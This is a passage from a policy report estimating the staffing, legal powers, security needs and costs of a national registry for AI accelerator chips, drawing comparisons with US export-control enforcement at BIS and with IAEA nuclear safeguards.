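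Inspectors also need the right to enter at a few hours' notice, have a server unplugged, connect a laptop to it and seal the server as evidence. The state can make these rights a condition of the operator's licence. But an undeclared warehouse has no licence, so the lawyers need a quick way to get a search warrant.

Penalties need careful drafting because a round of 460 checks finds only two or three of 1,000 missing chips. A fine of $100,000 for each missing chip found would come to about $230,000, while 1,000 H100s are worth roughly $31 million. The law should therefore let the registry order a full count at the operator's expense and base the fine on the total number of missing chips. Operators will appeal against large fines, and the registry will lose if its auditors can't show who handled the evidence.

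Rack maps and customer lists are trade secrets, so the law has to exempt them from public requests for information, punish employees who leak them and limit how foreign agencies may use them. These protections affect the agreements with exporting states, which may take longer to negotiate than the law takes to draft. The host state wants serial numbers for every delivery, while the exporting state wants to know where the chips are now and may want to use that information in court. Malaysia's minister said in November that he needed names and shipping manifests before he could act. Such an agreement would settle in advance who sends them and how quickly.

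Legal drafting continues after the law takes effect. Norway's government proposed further changes 30 days after its first data-center rules came into force, according to DLA Piper's *Nye regler for datasentervirksomhet*. The government's *Høringsnotat om endringer i datasenterforskriften* gives the aim as providing the authorities with the information they need to fight crime and protect national security in data centers. A compute registry would need the power to collect such information from the start.

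### A list worth stealing

The registry's 200,000 entries would fit on an ordinary laptop, so one careless or bribed employee could leak a list of hardware worth about $6 billion, with the address of every piece. Foreign intelligence services would want to know which companies hold the most computing power, and competitors would want to know how fast each company is growing.

Security staff can reduce the damage from a leak by storing serial numbers and rack positions separately and recording every search. Auditors' laptops should hold only the entries for the next visit. The audit samples also have to stay secret until the auditors arrive.

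Altered records are as dangerous as stolen ones. A dishonest employee could hide a diversion by changing a few lines, so every correction should need a second person's approval. The registry can also let outsiders detect later changes. At the end of each day, software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one entry, and sends it to a foreign agency. The code doesn't reveal where the chips are. If an observer later recalculates it from the stored records and gets a different result, somebody has changed the records. This check can't detect an entry that was false from the beginning.

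Watching for intruders day and night would take five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one employee works about 1,760 of them. A small office can't afford that, but the national cybersecurity center, if the state has one, probably already has a night shift that could do the monitoring. The registry would still need its own security specialist to control access and respond to alarms.

### Reconciling three sets of records

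Analysts compare what sellers say they shipped, what customs recorded and what operators declared. Software can match most deliveries by serial number. Deliveries are difficult to match when the customs entry describes them only as "computer servers", or when an importer split one shipment among four tenants.

Analysts also trace ownership. The US rule on remote access depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and the tenant named on the lease may be three companies away from that parent. An analyst collects company registers, shareholder lists and addresses, and looks for links such as a director shared by two supposedly unrelated tenants. Most tenants will be well-known firms that take half a day each to trace, but a few will take weeks.

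The next table assumes that office staff can spend 160 days a year on these tasks. This is more than the auditors' 120 days because the tasks already include answering operators' questions.

| Function | Main assumptions | Person-days a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 6 penalty or appeal cases at 15 days; 60 days on rules, 60 on foreign agreements, 50 on advice to inspectors, 40 on confidentiality | 300 | 2 |
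| Database and security | 1,300 weekly logs from operators at 20 minutes; 160 days on the database, 140 on security, 50 on helping operators | 404 | 3 |
| Analysis | 100 deliveries that software can't match, at one day; 100 holders at half a day; 10 difficult ownership cases at 10 days; 70 days on samples and reports | 320 | 2 |
| Total | | 1,024 | 7 |

Drafting the original law might take another 200 days of legal work, which lawyers on loan from the justice ministry could do. Each function needs at least two people, even where the estimated workload requires fewer, because the registry has to keep matching deliveries when an analyst is ill.

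### Why a small state pays more per chip

A state with a tenth of the reference state's accelerators could perhaps cut one of the seven posts. A state with a million accelerators would need more analysts and lawyers, but still only one law and one database. The costs below assume a loaded cost of $100,000 per employee.

| Accelerators | Office staff | Staff per 100,000 accelerators | Yearly cost per accelerator |
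|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6 | 30 | $30 |
| 200,000 | 7 | 3.5 | $3.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 1.2 | $1.20 |

Even $30 is only about 0.1% of the price of an H100, so the small state has more trouble finding six specialists than paying them.

A government can share some of these staff by placing the registry inside an existing regulator. Digi.no's *Ca 2 mill til Nkom for datasenter-tilsyn* (2024) reports that Norway proposed an extra 1.95 million kroner (about $180,000) for Nkom's new data-center duties, including registration and supervision. That might pay for one or two people. The following year, the ministry also told Nkom to prepare for supervising AI, in a supplement to its yearly instructions (*Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 2 2025*). The same lawyers and security staff can handle all these duties, as long as the ministry doesn't keep adding duties without adding people. But Norway's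 sum is a poor guide to the cost of a compute registry, because Nkom doesn't count chips. When the rules were new, its security director said that even the number of data-center operators in the country was uncertain.

Neighboring states could also share ownership research, because the same cloud companies rent space in several of them. The states would probably be less willing to share a database of locations.

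### What happened at BIS

The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), does similar office work on a much larger scale, and poor tools have hampered it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed more than 50 people for a 2022 study, *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*. Current and former officials said that BIS analysts relied mainly on Google searches and Microsoft Excel. The main trade database was so unreliable that running the same search twice could return different records. Its interface was also hard to use, so new analysts took a long time to become proficient.

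One interviewee told CSIS that enforcement officers spent 80% of their time looking for data and only 20% analysing it. The estimate of two analysts for the reference state assumes the opposite ratio. Under the conditions the interviewee described, the state would need eight analysts to do the same amount of analysis. CSIS claims that modern software could make analysts 5 to 10 times more productive. That figure deserves some caution because Accrete AI, an AI vendor, helped to fund the study, but the complaints about the existing system came from people who had used it.

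BIS grew from 403 funded posts in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. More than half of the new posts went to an office that deals with technology supply chains inside the United States. The division that issues export licences and writes the rules went from 217 posts to 218 over the same period. The number of licence applications it processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, which raised the workload from about 114 applications per post to 174.

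In 2016 BIS measured its workload by listing its tasks, how often staff did them and how long each one took, and it used the results for a five-year plan. GAO found no mention of the plan in budget requests after fiscal year 2017. Officials couldn't say what had happened to it because the employees involved had left. When BIS produced a new assessment in 2024, it did not give GAO the model behind the numbers. A registry could avoid these problems by recording the days spent on each visit, case and delivery, and by making sure more than one person knows how the estimates work.

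The auditors also found that BIS kept licensing information in several separate systems. Energy Department officials, who review licences, didn't always know that a report on a foreign buyer existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start a dispute process that would give them more information. A registry with separate customs, energy and ownership files could easily have the same problem.

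A Bloomberg investigation from April 2026, which ran in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, reports that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024. Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in the licensing division had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the division's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. An office that worked with allied governments on export controls had no staff left.

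Companies complained of long delays. The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that its members waited an average of 76 days for certain licences to export chips to allied countries in the first half of 2025. In a US-China Business Council survey, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 30% of respondents believed that BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% for other export-control agencies.

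The 2025 departures don't readily explain the delays, because nearly all of the increase in processing times came before them. The average time for all licences was 38 days in fiscal year 2023. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 gives 60 days for 2024 and 62 for 2025. BIS also points to a 43-day government shutdown. Several people told Bloomberg that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to review nearly every licence, which would cause delays however many officers he had. A person familiar with the bureau denied that tighter control had caused a backlog and described many of those who left as disgruntled. In a July letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Commerce Department whether reduced staffing was the cause.

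BIS inspections increased over the same period, from 1,509 checks on buyers in fiscal year 2023 to 1,840 in 2025. But *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, a CBS News report, cites an anonymous former official who said that enforcement officers found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, and that their directors did nothing about it. The department did not respond to CBS News. BIS has not added a company to its Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, since 9 October 2025.

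If the account is accurate, more analysts would not have solved the problem. The law creating a registry could require its director to act on a serious finding within, say, 30 days or give written reasons for not acting. The requirement would be easier to enforce if a copy of the reasons went to a parliamentary committee.

### Competing with the companies under inspection

The people a registry needs already have employers who can pay them well. Technicians who can spot a replica server work for operators and server makers, metering engineers work for utilities, and export-control lawyers can move to private firms. Matthew Borman and Eileen Albanese, two of the most experienced officials at BIS, both went to the law firm Akin Gump, and a former acting head of export enforcement joined the machinery maker Caterpillar, according to CBS News and Business Standard's *Trump admin pushes out official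 whose unit banned Chinese vehicles*. Two former federal prosecutors with years of export-control work have opened their own practice, according to Law360's *Ex-DOJ, Commerce Dept. Leaders Open Export Controls Shop*. Some of these officials left because the administration wanted them out, so better pay might not have kept them, but their new jobs show that there is private demand for their skills.

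No registry has advertised these posts, so they have no going rate. The pay gap will also vary a lot between countries, because technicians' salaries in Malaysia and Norway, for example, are very different. A ministry should ask local recruiters what operators pay before setting its own scale. About ten of the reference state's posts are likely to be hard to fill at ordinary civil-service rates: three former data-center technicians, the firmware specialist, three of the power engineers, the database security specialist and the two lawyers. Raising each of these salaries by $10,000 would cost $100,000 a year.

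The ministry could pay a supplement for scarce skills, reviewed every two or three years, or put the registry in a public body with its own pay scale. A supplement is quicker to introduce but may annoy colleagues who do equally demanding work without it. The ministry could pay part of the supplement as a bonus after three years, when an employee is most useful and most attractive to operators.

Operators could cover the cost through licence fees. In the UK, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give regulators more tools for recovering their costs, according to techUK's *What are the key areas of focus*. Basing the fee on a site's megawatts, rather than on the number of accelerators declared, would avoid giving operators another reason to declare too few.

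### Months before an auditor can work alone

New auditors need about six weeks of classes before they can join visits under supervision. The reference state's 50 scheduled visits a year need two auditors each, so six auditors would each make about 17 visits a year. If new auditors must complete eight supervised visits before leading one, that takes almost six months at this rate, and the whole training period is about seven months.

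Let t be the training period and T the time an auditor stays, both in months. If trainees add nothing to the team's output, the number of auditors the registry must employ to have six who can work independently is:

auditors employed = 6 / (1 − t/T)

With a training period of seven months, the registry needs about 8.5 auditors if they stay two years and 6.8 if they stay five. The extra 1.7 posts cost roughly $170,000 a year at $100,000 each. For the same money, the registry could instead give each of the 6.8 auditors a $25,000 supplement. Trainees do some useful work, which reduces the saving a little, but vacancies and trainers' time increase it.

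Some new employees will leave before they finish training. In 2025, about 19% of probationary employees left the 11 US agencies that GAO studied, compared with about 15% of all staff, according to E&E News' *Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit*. The year was unusual because the government was cutting its workforce, though more than three-quarters of the probationary employees who left did so voluntarily. At that rate, a registry that hired ten specialists would lose about two in the first year.

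The first recruits have nobody to supervise them. A host state could bring in two experienced people for a year, perhaps a retired nuclear inspector for the procedures and an engineer from a server maker for the hardware. It could also send the recruits on inspections with BIS officers posted abroad, who made most of the bureau's 1,840 checks.

Secondments from customs, the police or the national metrology institute are a good way to fill the other posts, if they last long enough. Someone who needs seven months of training has five months left for independent visits in a one-year secondment, and 17 in a two-year one. Specialists who already have the skill the registry wants, such as metering engineers, could be useful much sooner. The registry should agree on the dates in writing, because the home agency will want its best people back when it gets busy.

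### When inspectors come from operators

Barring former employees from inspecting an operator's sites for a few years can leave very few people to do it. If one of the reference state's six auditors can't inspect a particular operator, 10 of the 15 possible pairs remain, and if three can't, only three pairs remain. If those three are the former technicians, and every pair needs someone who knows hardware, the firmware specialist has to go on every visit to that operator with one of the two investigators.

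Former employers can also influence staff through money. Many technology companies pay employees partly in shares that they receive over several years. An auditor who still holds such shares would lose money if a scandal hurt the company, so new recruits should sell them or stay away from the company's sites until they do. Analysts need a stricter rule, because they learn of large chip deliveries before investors do. The registry should ban them from trading shares in chip makers, server makers and cloud companies.

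Staff seconded from operators can teach courses and build practice servers, but because they expect to go back, they shouldn't see the database or visit a competitor.

The most awkward conflict of interest arises when an operator offers an auditor a job. Employees should have to report such offers at once and stop working on that company's files. Banning them from joining any inspected company for six months after they leave would protect the registry further, but in a small country few other employers may need their skills. The state would therefore probably have to pay them during the ban. At $100,000 a year, paying two former auditors for six months each would cost $100,000, which is worth spending to keep auditors from going easy on a future employer.

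## Staffing of the IAEA and of national nuclear regulators

The estimates so far give the reference state a staff of 17: six auditors, four power engineers and seven office staff. No working compute registry exists for comparison, but the IAEA has checked other people's inventories for decades and publishes its staff numbers. At its average staffing rate, 25 sites would need about five inspectors and ten or eleven support staff. That is close to the estimate, though partly by luck. The IAEA has extra work because it must measure material that nobody can count, but it has less to check because national accounting bodies review the figures before its inspectors arrive.

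### What the IAEA spends on safeguards

In 2023 the IAEA's Department of Safeguards had 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million and another €28 million from outside that budget, according to its fact sheet for the year. It covered 1,367 nuclear facilities and "locations outside facilities", such as university laboratories that hold small amounts of nuclear material. Its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verifications and spent over 14,000 days in the field, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The IAEA reports similar numbers of verifications and locations for 2024, when it applied safeguards for 190 states.

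Earlier fact sheets show how little the fieldwork changes from year to year.

| Year | Staff | Regular budget (€ million) | Other funding (€ million) | Verifications | Days in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 918, including contractors | 138.6 | 18.9 | 3,011 | 13,612 |
| 2020 | 875 | 145 | 27 | 2,856 | 12,767 |
| 2022 | 858 | 152 | 26 | 2,975 | 14,066 |
| 2023 | 848 | 162 | 28 | over 3,000 | over 14,000 |

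The IAEA's 2018 headcount includes contractors, so the department may not have lost 70 employees since then. In 2020, inspectors spent 12,767 days in the field and, according to the IAEA, also spent 2,362 days in quarantine. The IAEA's fact sheet for 2022 gives 14,066 field days, but one of its web pages mistakenly pairs the 2020 total with the 2022 verifications.

From 2018 to 2023, the IAEA's regular budget rose by 17% and the number of days in the field rose by about 3%. The budget figures are not adjusted for inflation, so much of the difference probably comes from higher prices and salaries. The costs of a registry with a fixed number of sites are likewise likely to rise every year, even if auditors make no more visits.

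### How many of the staff are inspectors

Sources differ on the number of IAEA inspectors. The IAEA's Bulletin describes a department of around 870 people with a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly go into the field, and an IAEA brochure gives "over 275". heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350, which may include people who are authorised to inspect but travel less often. The choice of figure noticeably changes the ratios for 2023, which use 14,000 field days.

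| Ratio | With 275 inspectors | With 350 inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Locations per inspector | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Field days per inspector | 51 | 40 |
| Other safeguards staff per inspector | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The core group is the better match for the registry's auditors, who also travel regularly. If other staff did some of the 14,000 days, the true average for the core group is below 51 days. Some of the 14,000 may also have been travel or rest days.

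Even 51 days is less than a quarter of a working year. The reference state's six auditors would average about the same, at 54 days each. Together they would spend 200 person-days a year at sites or travelling for scheduled visits, 83 checking the sample and about 40 on short-notice visits, for a total of about 323. Each auditor's 120 available days also have to cover documents, reports and investigations. A finance ministry that expected every auditor to spend all 120 days in data centers would be asking for more than twice the IAEA average.

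### What a day in the field costs

Dividing the department's whole budget by its field days gives a surprisingly high price.

| Cost in 2023 | Regular budget only | With other funding |
|---|---|---|
| Per field day | €11,600 | €13,600 |
| Per verification | €54,000 | €63,000 |
| Per location | €119,000 | €139,000 |
| Per member of staff | €191,000 | €224,000 |

An IAEA verification costs roughly 18 times the $3,000 per inspection implied by Aarne and Grunewald's proposal for private chip auditors, if a euro is treated as worth a dollar. The figures are not directly comparable, because the private auditors' fees would cover their own time and travel, while the IAEA's budget also pays for laboratories, satellite images, cameras, databases and the analysts who interpret the evidence.

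Travel is a small part of the IAEA's spending. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €18.2 million to travel across the whole organisation in 2026, or 4% of its operating budget, and €324.1 million to salaries and benefits, or 74%. Inspectors probably account for a disproportionate share of the travel, but staff are still the main cost. A registry whose auditors never leave the country would save on flights, but its total cost would not be much lower.

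By June 2025 the department had about 55,600 items of equipment in use, which had cost over €259 million, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). That is about €305,000 for each of the 848 staff. From the late 2020s, the department expects to need more money to replace equipment than it has received in the past. A registry needs laptops, test servers and reference meters instead of radiation detectors, so its equipment should cost far less, but it should budget for replacements from the first year.

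IAEA (2019) reports that looking after the agency's equipment took 1,003.5 days of fieldwork in 2018, excluding travel and rest, or about one day for every 14 in the year's field total. The reference state's engineers have a proportionally much heavier schedule, with 170 person-days a year for checking meters and seals. This is partly because a meter check also tests the operator's declaration, and because the 170 days include travel and office work. Still, the IAEA's cameras, detectors and electronic seals were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. If the registry's meters were similarly reliable, engineers could visit the small sites every second year and save 60 person-days.

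The reference state could make a similar saving on cameras. At the end of 2018 the IAEA had 1,563 cameras at 277 facilities, or between five and six at each. Putting two in every aisle of the state's data centers would take more than 600 cameras, or about 25 per site, and cost $1.9 million. At the IAEA's average per facility, the state would need 141, which would cost about $420,000. Those 141 would have to cover the loading docks, the storerooms and the doors of the halls, where anyone removing a server has to pass.

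### Training an inspector

New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course with ten modules. Eleven people completed it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven started in March 2025. The registry's auditors would need about seven months before they could lead a visit, which is close to the length of the IAEA course. However, the IAEA course is formal training, while most of the auditors' seven months would be supervised work.

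The IAEA gave 78 courses for its safeguards staff that year, counting repeats, and held 34 of them outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities that member states made available. Inspectors practise on real equipment at these facilities. The registry would need similar access to a data-center hall, preferably one owned by a university or a government computing center, because an operator that lent its own hall would learn how the auditors work.

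An IAEA class of eleven would make up almost two full teams of auditors in the reference state. The state's registry might recruit only one or two people a year, and it can't sensibly run a six-week course for one person. Several host states could share a course, or the registry could hire every second year and accept a vacancy in between.

Even the IAEA has to work to recruit technical staff. In 2024 it launched a program to attract more candidates for junior technical posts, and it is looking for outside funding for up to 20 of them.

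### Why a safety regulator is the wrong comparison

A minister who asks for a nuclear comparison will probably be given staffing figures for the nuclear safety regulator, usually the largest and best-known body in the field. Its staff assess reactor designs, inspect cooling systems, license operators and prepare for accidents. A compute registry needs no equivalent staff, because it doesn't need to know whether a data center is well built. A closer comparison is the much smaller group of people who keep the accounts of nuclear material. Dividing a safety regulator's entire staff by its number of reactors would greatly overstate how many people a registry needs.

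At the IAEA the proportions are reversed. Its 2026 operating budget gives €42.8 million to nuclear safety and security and €171.4 million to verification, because states regulate the safety of their own reactors while the IAEA mainly sets standards and advises. The gap is narrower when unfunded work, capital spending and technical cooperation are included, with €139.1 million for safety and security and €223.7 million for verification. Anyone borrowing a ratio from a nuclear body therefore needs to know whether its staff work on safety or verification.

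States have organised material accounting in several ways, and each has an equivalent for chips. Australia has a small safeguards office in its foreign affairs department and a separate agency for radiation safety. The safeguards staff therefore work in the same department as the diplomats who negotiate with supplier countries, which would also suit a host state that depends on American export licences. In Japan, a specialised organisation carries out inspections on the regulator's behalf. A host state could similarly delegate inspections to its metrology institute if its trade ministry had no staff able to open and inspect a server.

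Argentina and Brazil share an accounting agency, ABACC, which has a small permanent staff and borrows inspectors from the two countries' nuclear authorities. Each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. Two neighboring host states could exchange auditors the same way, which would make it harder for either government to hide missing chips. The arrangement works best if the same inspectors return every year, because new ones have to be trained. If the reference state borrowed people for 20 days each, it would need 33 of them to do its auditors' 653 person-days of work a year. Training each of them for six weeks would take 990 person-days, about 50% more than the year's inspections.

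In the European Union, inspectors from the European Commission check nuclear material under the treaty that set up the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Member states still have their own authorities, but a small authority can rely on the Commission for expertise it could not afford on its own.

### The United Kingdom after Euratom

When the United Kingdom left Euratom, it had to replace the Euratom inspectors who had checked its civil nuclear sites for decades, including the large plutonium stores at Sellafield. The government gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave Euratom along with the EU. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), already the country's nuclear safety regulator, took over the accounting system for nuclear material when the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020.

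In those 45 months, Parliament passed a law on nuclear safeguards and the government wrote detailed regulations under it. The government also concluded new agreements with the IAEA and with supplier countries such as the United States. ONR recruited and trained safeguards inspectors and set up an IT system to receive the operators' accounts. The original deadline was March 2019, but the transition period extended it by 21 months.

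A host state would start with disadvantages the UK did not have. British operators had been keeping accounts to Euratom's standards for years, and ONR already had lawyers, secure offices and inspectors who were used to entering nuclear sites. Data-center operators have never had to submit accounts of this kind, and in many host states no agency has the power to inspect their servers. But the UK had the harder job of accounting for bulk plutonium.

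The British case also shows why the work has to run in parallel. If a host state spent a year each on its law, foreign agreements, hiring and the database, in turn, it would open its registry after four years. By then most of its accelerators might be a generation newer than the ones it had planned for. It could instead start hiring auditors and collecting voluntary declarations while the law was still in draft, and use the declarations to test the database.

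### What the IAEA advises about staffing

The IAEA does not appear to prescribe a number of staff for a national accounting system, but it helps states find out what they lack. The right number of staff depends on how many facilities the state has and what those facilities do.

The IAEA sends advisory missions, on request, to review a state's national system and recommend improvements. Two took place in the year to June 2025, in Bolivia and Cameroon. Both countries are also in a longer program called COMPASS, along with Bangladesh and Ghana. The program's 20 activities that year included two reviews of regulations, two national training courses and a mock inspection. The IAEA also uses a questionnaire to assess how well national systems perform and where they need help.

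A mock inspection would be particularly useful for a registry. A cooperative operator could remove ten servers from a hall and swap the labels on another ten, without telling the auditors which ones. The auditors' detection rate and the time each check took would then replace several of the estimates used for the reference state.

The IAEA has a method for assessing the skills of a regulator's staff, called Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competence Needs. It sorts skills into four groups: the legal basis of the work, technical subjects, regulatory practice such as inspection, and personal skills such as communication. Managers decide what level each post requires, compare that with what the person in the post can do, and fill the gaps by training, hiring or using outside experts. In the reference state, the former technicians would probably be weak in regulatory practice, and the former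 customs investigators in technical subjects. Managers would also find that the registry needs an outside expert to call when its only firmware specialist is away.

National accounting bodies vary so much partly because many states have little or no nuclear material to account for. About 100 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements have a small quantities protocol, which relaxes the usual duties for such states. Thirteen of these states still use the original version, which suspends the state's duty to send a first report on all its material and the IAEA's right to carry out checks there. The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about those thirteen.

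Supplier governments could offer a similar concession to countries with only a few hundred accelerators, where a full registry would be disproportionate. They should still insist on an initial inventory and the right to inspect, because otherwise nobody could tell when a country had too many accelerators to qualify.

The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists strengthening national systems among 17 top priorities for which the agency needs outside support. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA trained more than 358 experts from 147 states, on average between two and three per state. Chip registries would at first have no equivalent body to train their staff, so the first few host states would have to write the courses themselves. Chip makers know the hardware best and could contribute, as long as they did not train auditors to rely on the makers' own sales records.

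### Who pays

Nuclear safety regulators commonly charge the companies they license. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget through fees. The IAEA relies mainly on its member states, whose contributions make up €439.0 million of its expected regular income of €445.7 million in 2026. It expects to recover only €1.5 million under safeguards agreements.

Relying on governments has left the IAEA short of money. Member states agreed to hold the 2026 budget at the 2025 level, without the 3.8% increase the IAEA had calculated for rising prices. That increase would have given verification about €6.5 million more. The verification department needs €223.7 million in total for 2026, but the regular budget does not cover €51.3 million, or 23%, of that. The regular budget covers inspections, while improvements to equipment and methods depend heavily on contributions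 from states and other partners.

If the reference state spent as much per site as the IAEA does, its registry would cost between €3.0 million and €3.5 million a year. Spread over 400 megawatts, that is an annual fee of about €7,400 to €8,700 per megawatt, or €15 to €17 per accelerator. A 5-megawatt site would pay up to €43,000 a year. The fee should cover only the power that supplies accelerators, because operators of ordinary web servers would have reason to object to paying the same rate.

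A registry funded entirely by fees would be vulnerable to site closures. If the largest operator closed a 60-megawatt site, the registry would lose 15% of its income, but its costs would hardly fall. The government could guarantee the cost of the office staff and use fees to pay for inspections, which vary with the number of sites.

### Where chips are easier to check

A compute registry can identify chips by serial number, so it does not need a large part of the laboratory work that the IAEA does. In 2022 IAEA inspectors collected 604 samples of nuclear material and 516 environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared activity. In 2018 the median time from collection to final evaluation was 118 days for uranium samples and 143 days for environmental samples. An auditor with a laptop can test a working accelerator by attestation in 15 minutes and discuss the result with the operator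 the same day.

A compute registry's accounts are also simpler than the IAEA's. In 2018 the IAEA prepared 202 statistical reports on the balance of nuclear material at 52 facilities, whereas a registry compares two lists of serial numbers, and software can do most of that. Registry auditors don't need radiation protection. The IAEA handed out more than 14,000 pieces of protective equipment in 2018 and checked over 22,000 items for contamination.

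The available figures do not show how many safeguards staff do these jobs. If a registry could do without a quarter of the IAEA's support staff, the total for 25 sites would fall from 15.5 to about 13.

A registry also works in one country and usually in one or two languages, whereas the IAEA has to send people to 190 states and has regional offices in Canada and Japan. If a label is missing, a registry auditor can go back the following week, while an IAEA inspector may have to arrange a new trip.

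### Where chips are harder to check

Accelerators don't stay in place for long. If operators replaced their stock every five years, the reference state would have 40,000 accelerators arriving and 40,000 leaving each year, many times more than the about 900 that fail. Any of those departures could be a diversion recorded as scrap or a sale.

If 1,000 of the 40,000 departures were false, staff would need to trace only 91 chips a year to the recycler or the new owner to have a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry, according to the sampling formula. At half a day each, this would take about 45 person-days a year, which the reference state's estimates do not yet include. Tracing a chip that has gone abroad would take longer and might need help from a foreign government.

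Seals are less useful for chips than for nuclear material. The IAEA verified 25,600 seals in 2022, or about 19 for every location. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, so inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. But technicians need to open racks to make repairs. In the cluster described earlier, 3.83% of servers were faulty at any time. If each fault in the reference state lasted a week and required opening the rack, technicians would open each rack about eight times a year. Seals make more sense on spare servers in a warehouse and on crates in transit.

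Even the IAEA finds it difficult to track equipment that moves. One of its 17 priorities is tracking casks of nuclear material in transport without an inspector present, and it has begun a separate project on reactors that move or operate at sea. A server with eight accelerators can be moved in a van without attracting attention.

The IAEA also ranks the routes a state could use to obtain weapons material by how long each would take. It calls a route "near term" if it would take two years or less, and checks short routes and the most sensitive material more often. Chips can cross a border within a day of leaving the rack, so a registry can't use the same categories. It could still rank sites by how easily an operator could remove many chips unnoticed. A warehouse holding 1,000 boxed accelerators near a port would rank above a hall where 30,000 are working for well-known customers.

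Chips also leave no physical trace, so an empty rack gives no clue to where its servers went. Nuclear inspectors can use radiation detectors and swabs to find material that should not be there, or signs that it once was. The IAEA also looks for undeclared sites by studying trade data and commercial satellite images, of which it bought 1,768 in 2023. Satellite images would be less useful to a registry, because a small hall of accelerators can look like any other office or warehouse.

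### The ratios applied to 25 sites

The next table applies the IAEA's averages for 2023, with 275 inspectors, to the reference state.

| Measure | At the IAEA's average rate | Estimate for the reference state |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 55 | 60 |
| Field days a year | 256 | 203 at sites, 323 with travel |
| Inspectors or auditors | 5.0 | 6 |
| Other staff | 10.5 | 11 |
| Total staff | 15.5 | 17 |

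With 350 inspectors, the same calculation gives 6.4 inspectors and 9.1 other staff. The total does not change.

The match is good enough to rule out some staffing plans. A registry with two people could not visit 25 sites as often as the IAEA visits its locations, and one with a hundred would be hard to justify. But the IAEA's average covers everything from laboratories with a small amount of uranium to plants that handle tonnes of it. The reference state's sites all have at least 2,500 accelerators, so none of them resembles a university laboratory. If half of the IAEA's 1,367 locations needed almost no work, the other half would have one inspector for every 2.5 locations. At that ratio, the reference state would need ten inspectors and 31 staff in total.

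The IAEA's figures also leave out the national accounting bodies, although the IAEA acknowledges that its own effectiveness depends largely on theirs. A registry has to do the work of both. If national bodies employed as many people per location as the IAEA does, the combined ratio would again give 31 staff for 25 sites.

The plausible range is therefore about 13 to 31, and 17 is near the lower end. A registry can reasonably be leaner than the nuclear system because its items are countable and its sites are close together. But the state should treat 17 as the number for a registry that is working well, with prompt declarations and few serious investigations. It may need several more in the first years, when records are poor and half the auditors are still in training.

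Field days per inspector is probably the most useful of the IAEA's ratios to a registry's director, because it depends less than the others on site size or type of material. If the auditors average 20 days a year in the field, paperwork or vacancies are keeping them in the office. If they average 90, they are probably skimping on preparation and reports, and the registry should hire more auditors before it lowers its detection threshold.

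## Published budgets and cost estimates for overseeing AI chips

The IAEA's staffing ratios apply reasonably well to chips, but its costs don't. Two other sources are closer to a registry's work. Baker estimated how many chips an international inspectorate would have to examine, but not what the work would cost. BIS has told Congress how much it wants to spend on new enforcement staff, without saying how many missing chips they should be able to find. A host state has to combine the two sources itself.

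### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections

Baker considers an international treaty under which inspectors would check that nobody had removed or tampered with large numbers of AI chips. In an appendix to his study, he compares their work with the IAEA's by number of inspections, number of items examined and output lost to interruptions. He concludes that the direct costs would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, meaning less than ten times as large.

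Inspectors could visit every large data center and modern chip factory in the world twice a year, even at the highest estimate of the number of data centers, without exceeding the 2,900 inspections a year that the IAEA made in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centers ranged from 100 to 1,000, and Baker presumed that far fewer held the most advanced AI chips. The main chip manufacturers each reported fewer than 20 modern factories.

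For the number of items, Baker started with the physical inventories that the IAEA takes at most of about 700 nuclear facilities. He assumed that inspectors reach 80% of them and examine 250 items at each, which comes to 140,000 items a year. They also check 25,000 seals. To get the equivalent number of chips, he used a variant of the sampling formula:

n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

n is the number of chips to examine each year, F is the number of rounds a year, and p is the detection probability. As before, M is the number of missing chips and N is the total number of chips. The formula allows for inspectors picking the same chip twice, so it gives a slightly larger sample than necessary.

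Baker set N, the total number of chips, at 2.5 billion, far more than existed, and assumed that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips running for a year. He notes that training PaLM, a Google language model, took about 6,000 chips for two months. With one round of inspections a year, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips for a 90% chance of detecting a violation involving 100,000 chips, and 580,000 for one involving 10,000. The larger sample is about four times the IAEA's 140,000 items.

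If the world had more than 2.5 billion chips, the sample would grow in proportion, but Baker argues that the world economy would have to grow too. At $1,000 each, 2.5 billion chips would cost $2.5 trillion, about as much as the world spends on research and development. Even if chip spending rose to 20% of gross world product, the number of chips examined per dollar of world output would rise at most eightfold.

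This argument applies better to the world as a whole than to a single host country, where the stock of chips can grow much faster than the economy. A country with 1% of the world's accelerators and 0.1% of the world's economic output would bear ten times the average burden relative to its output.

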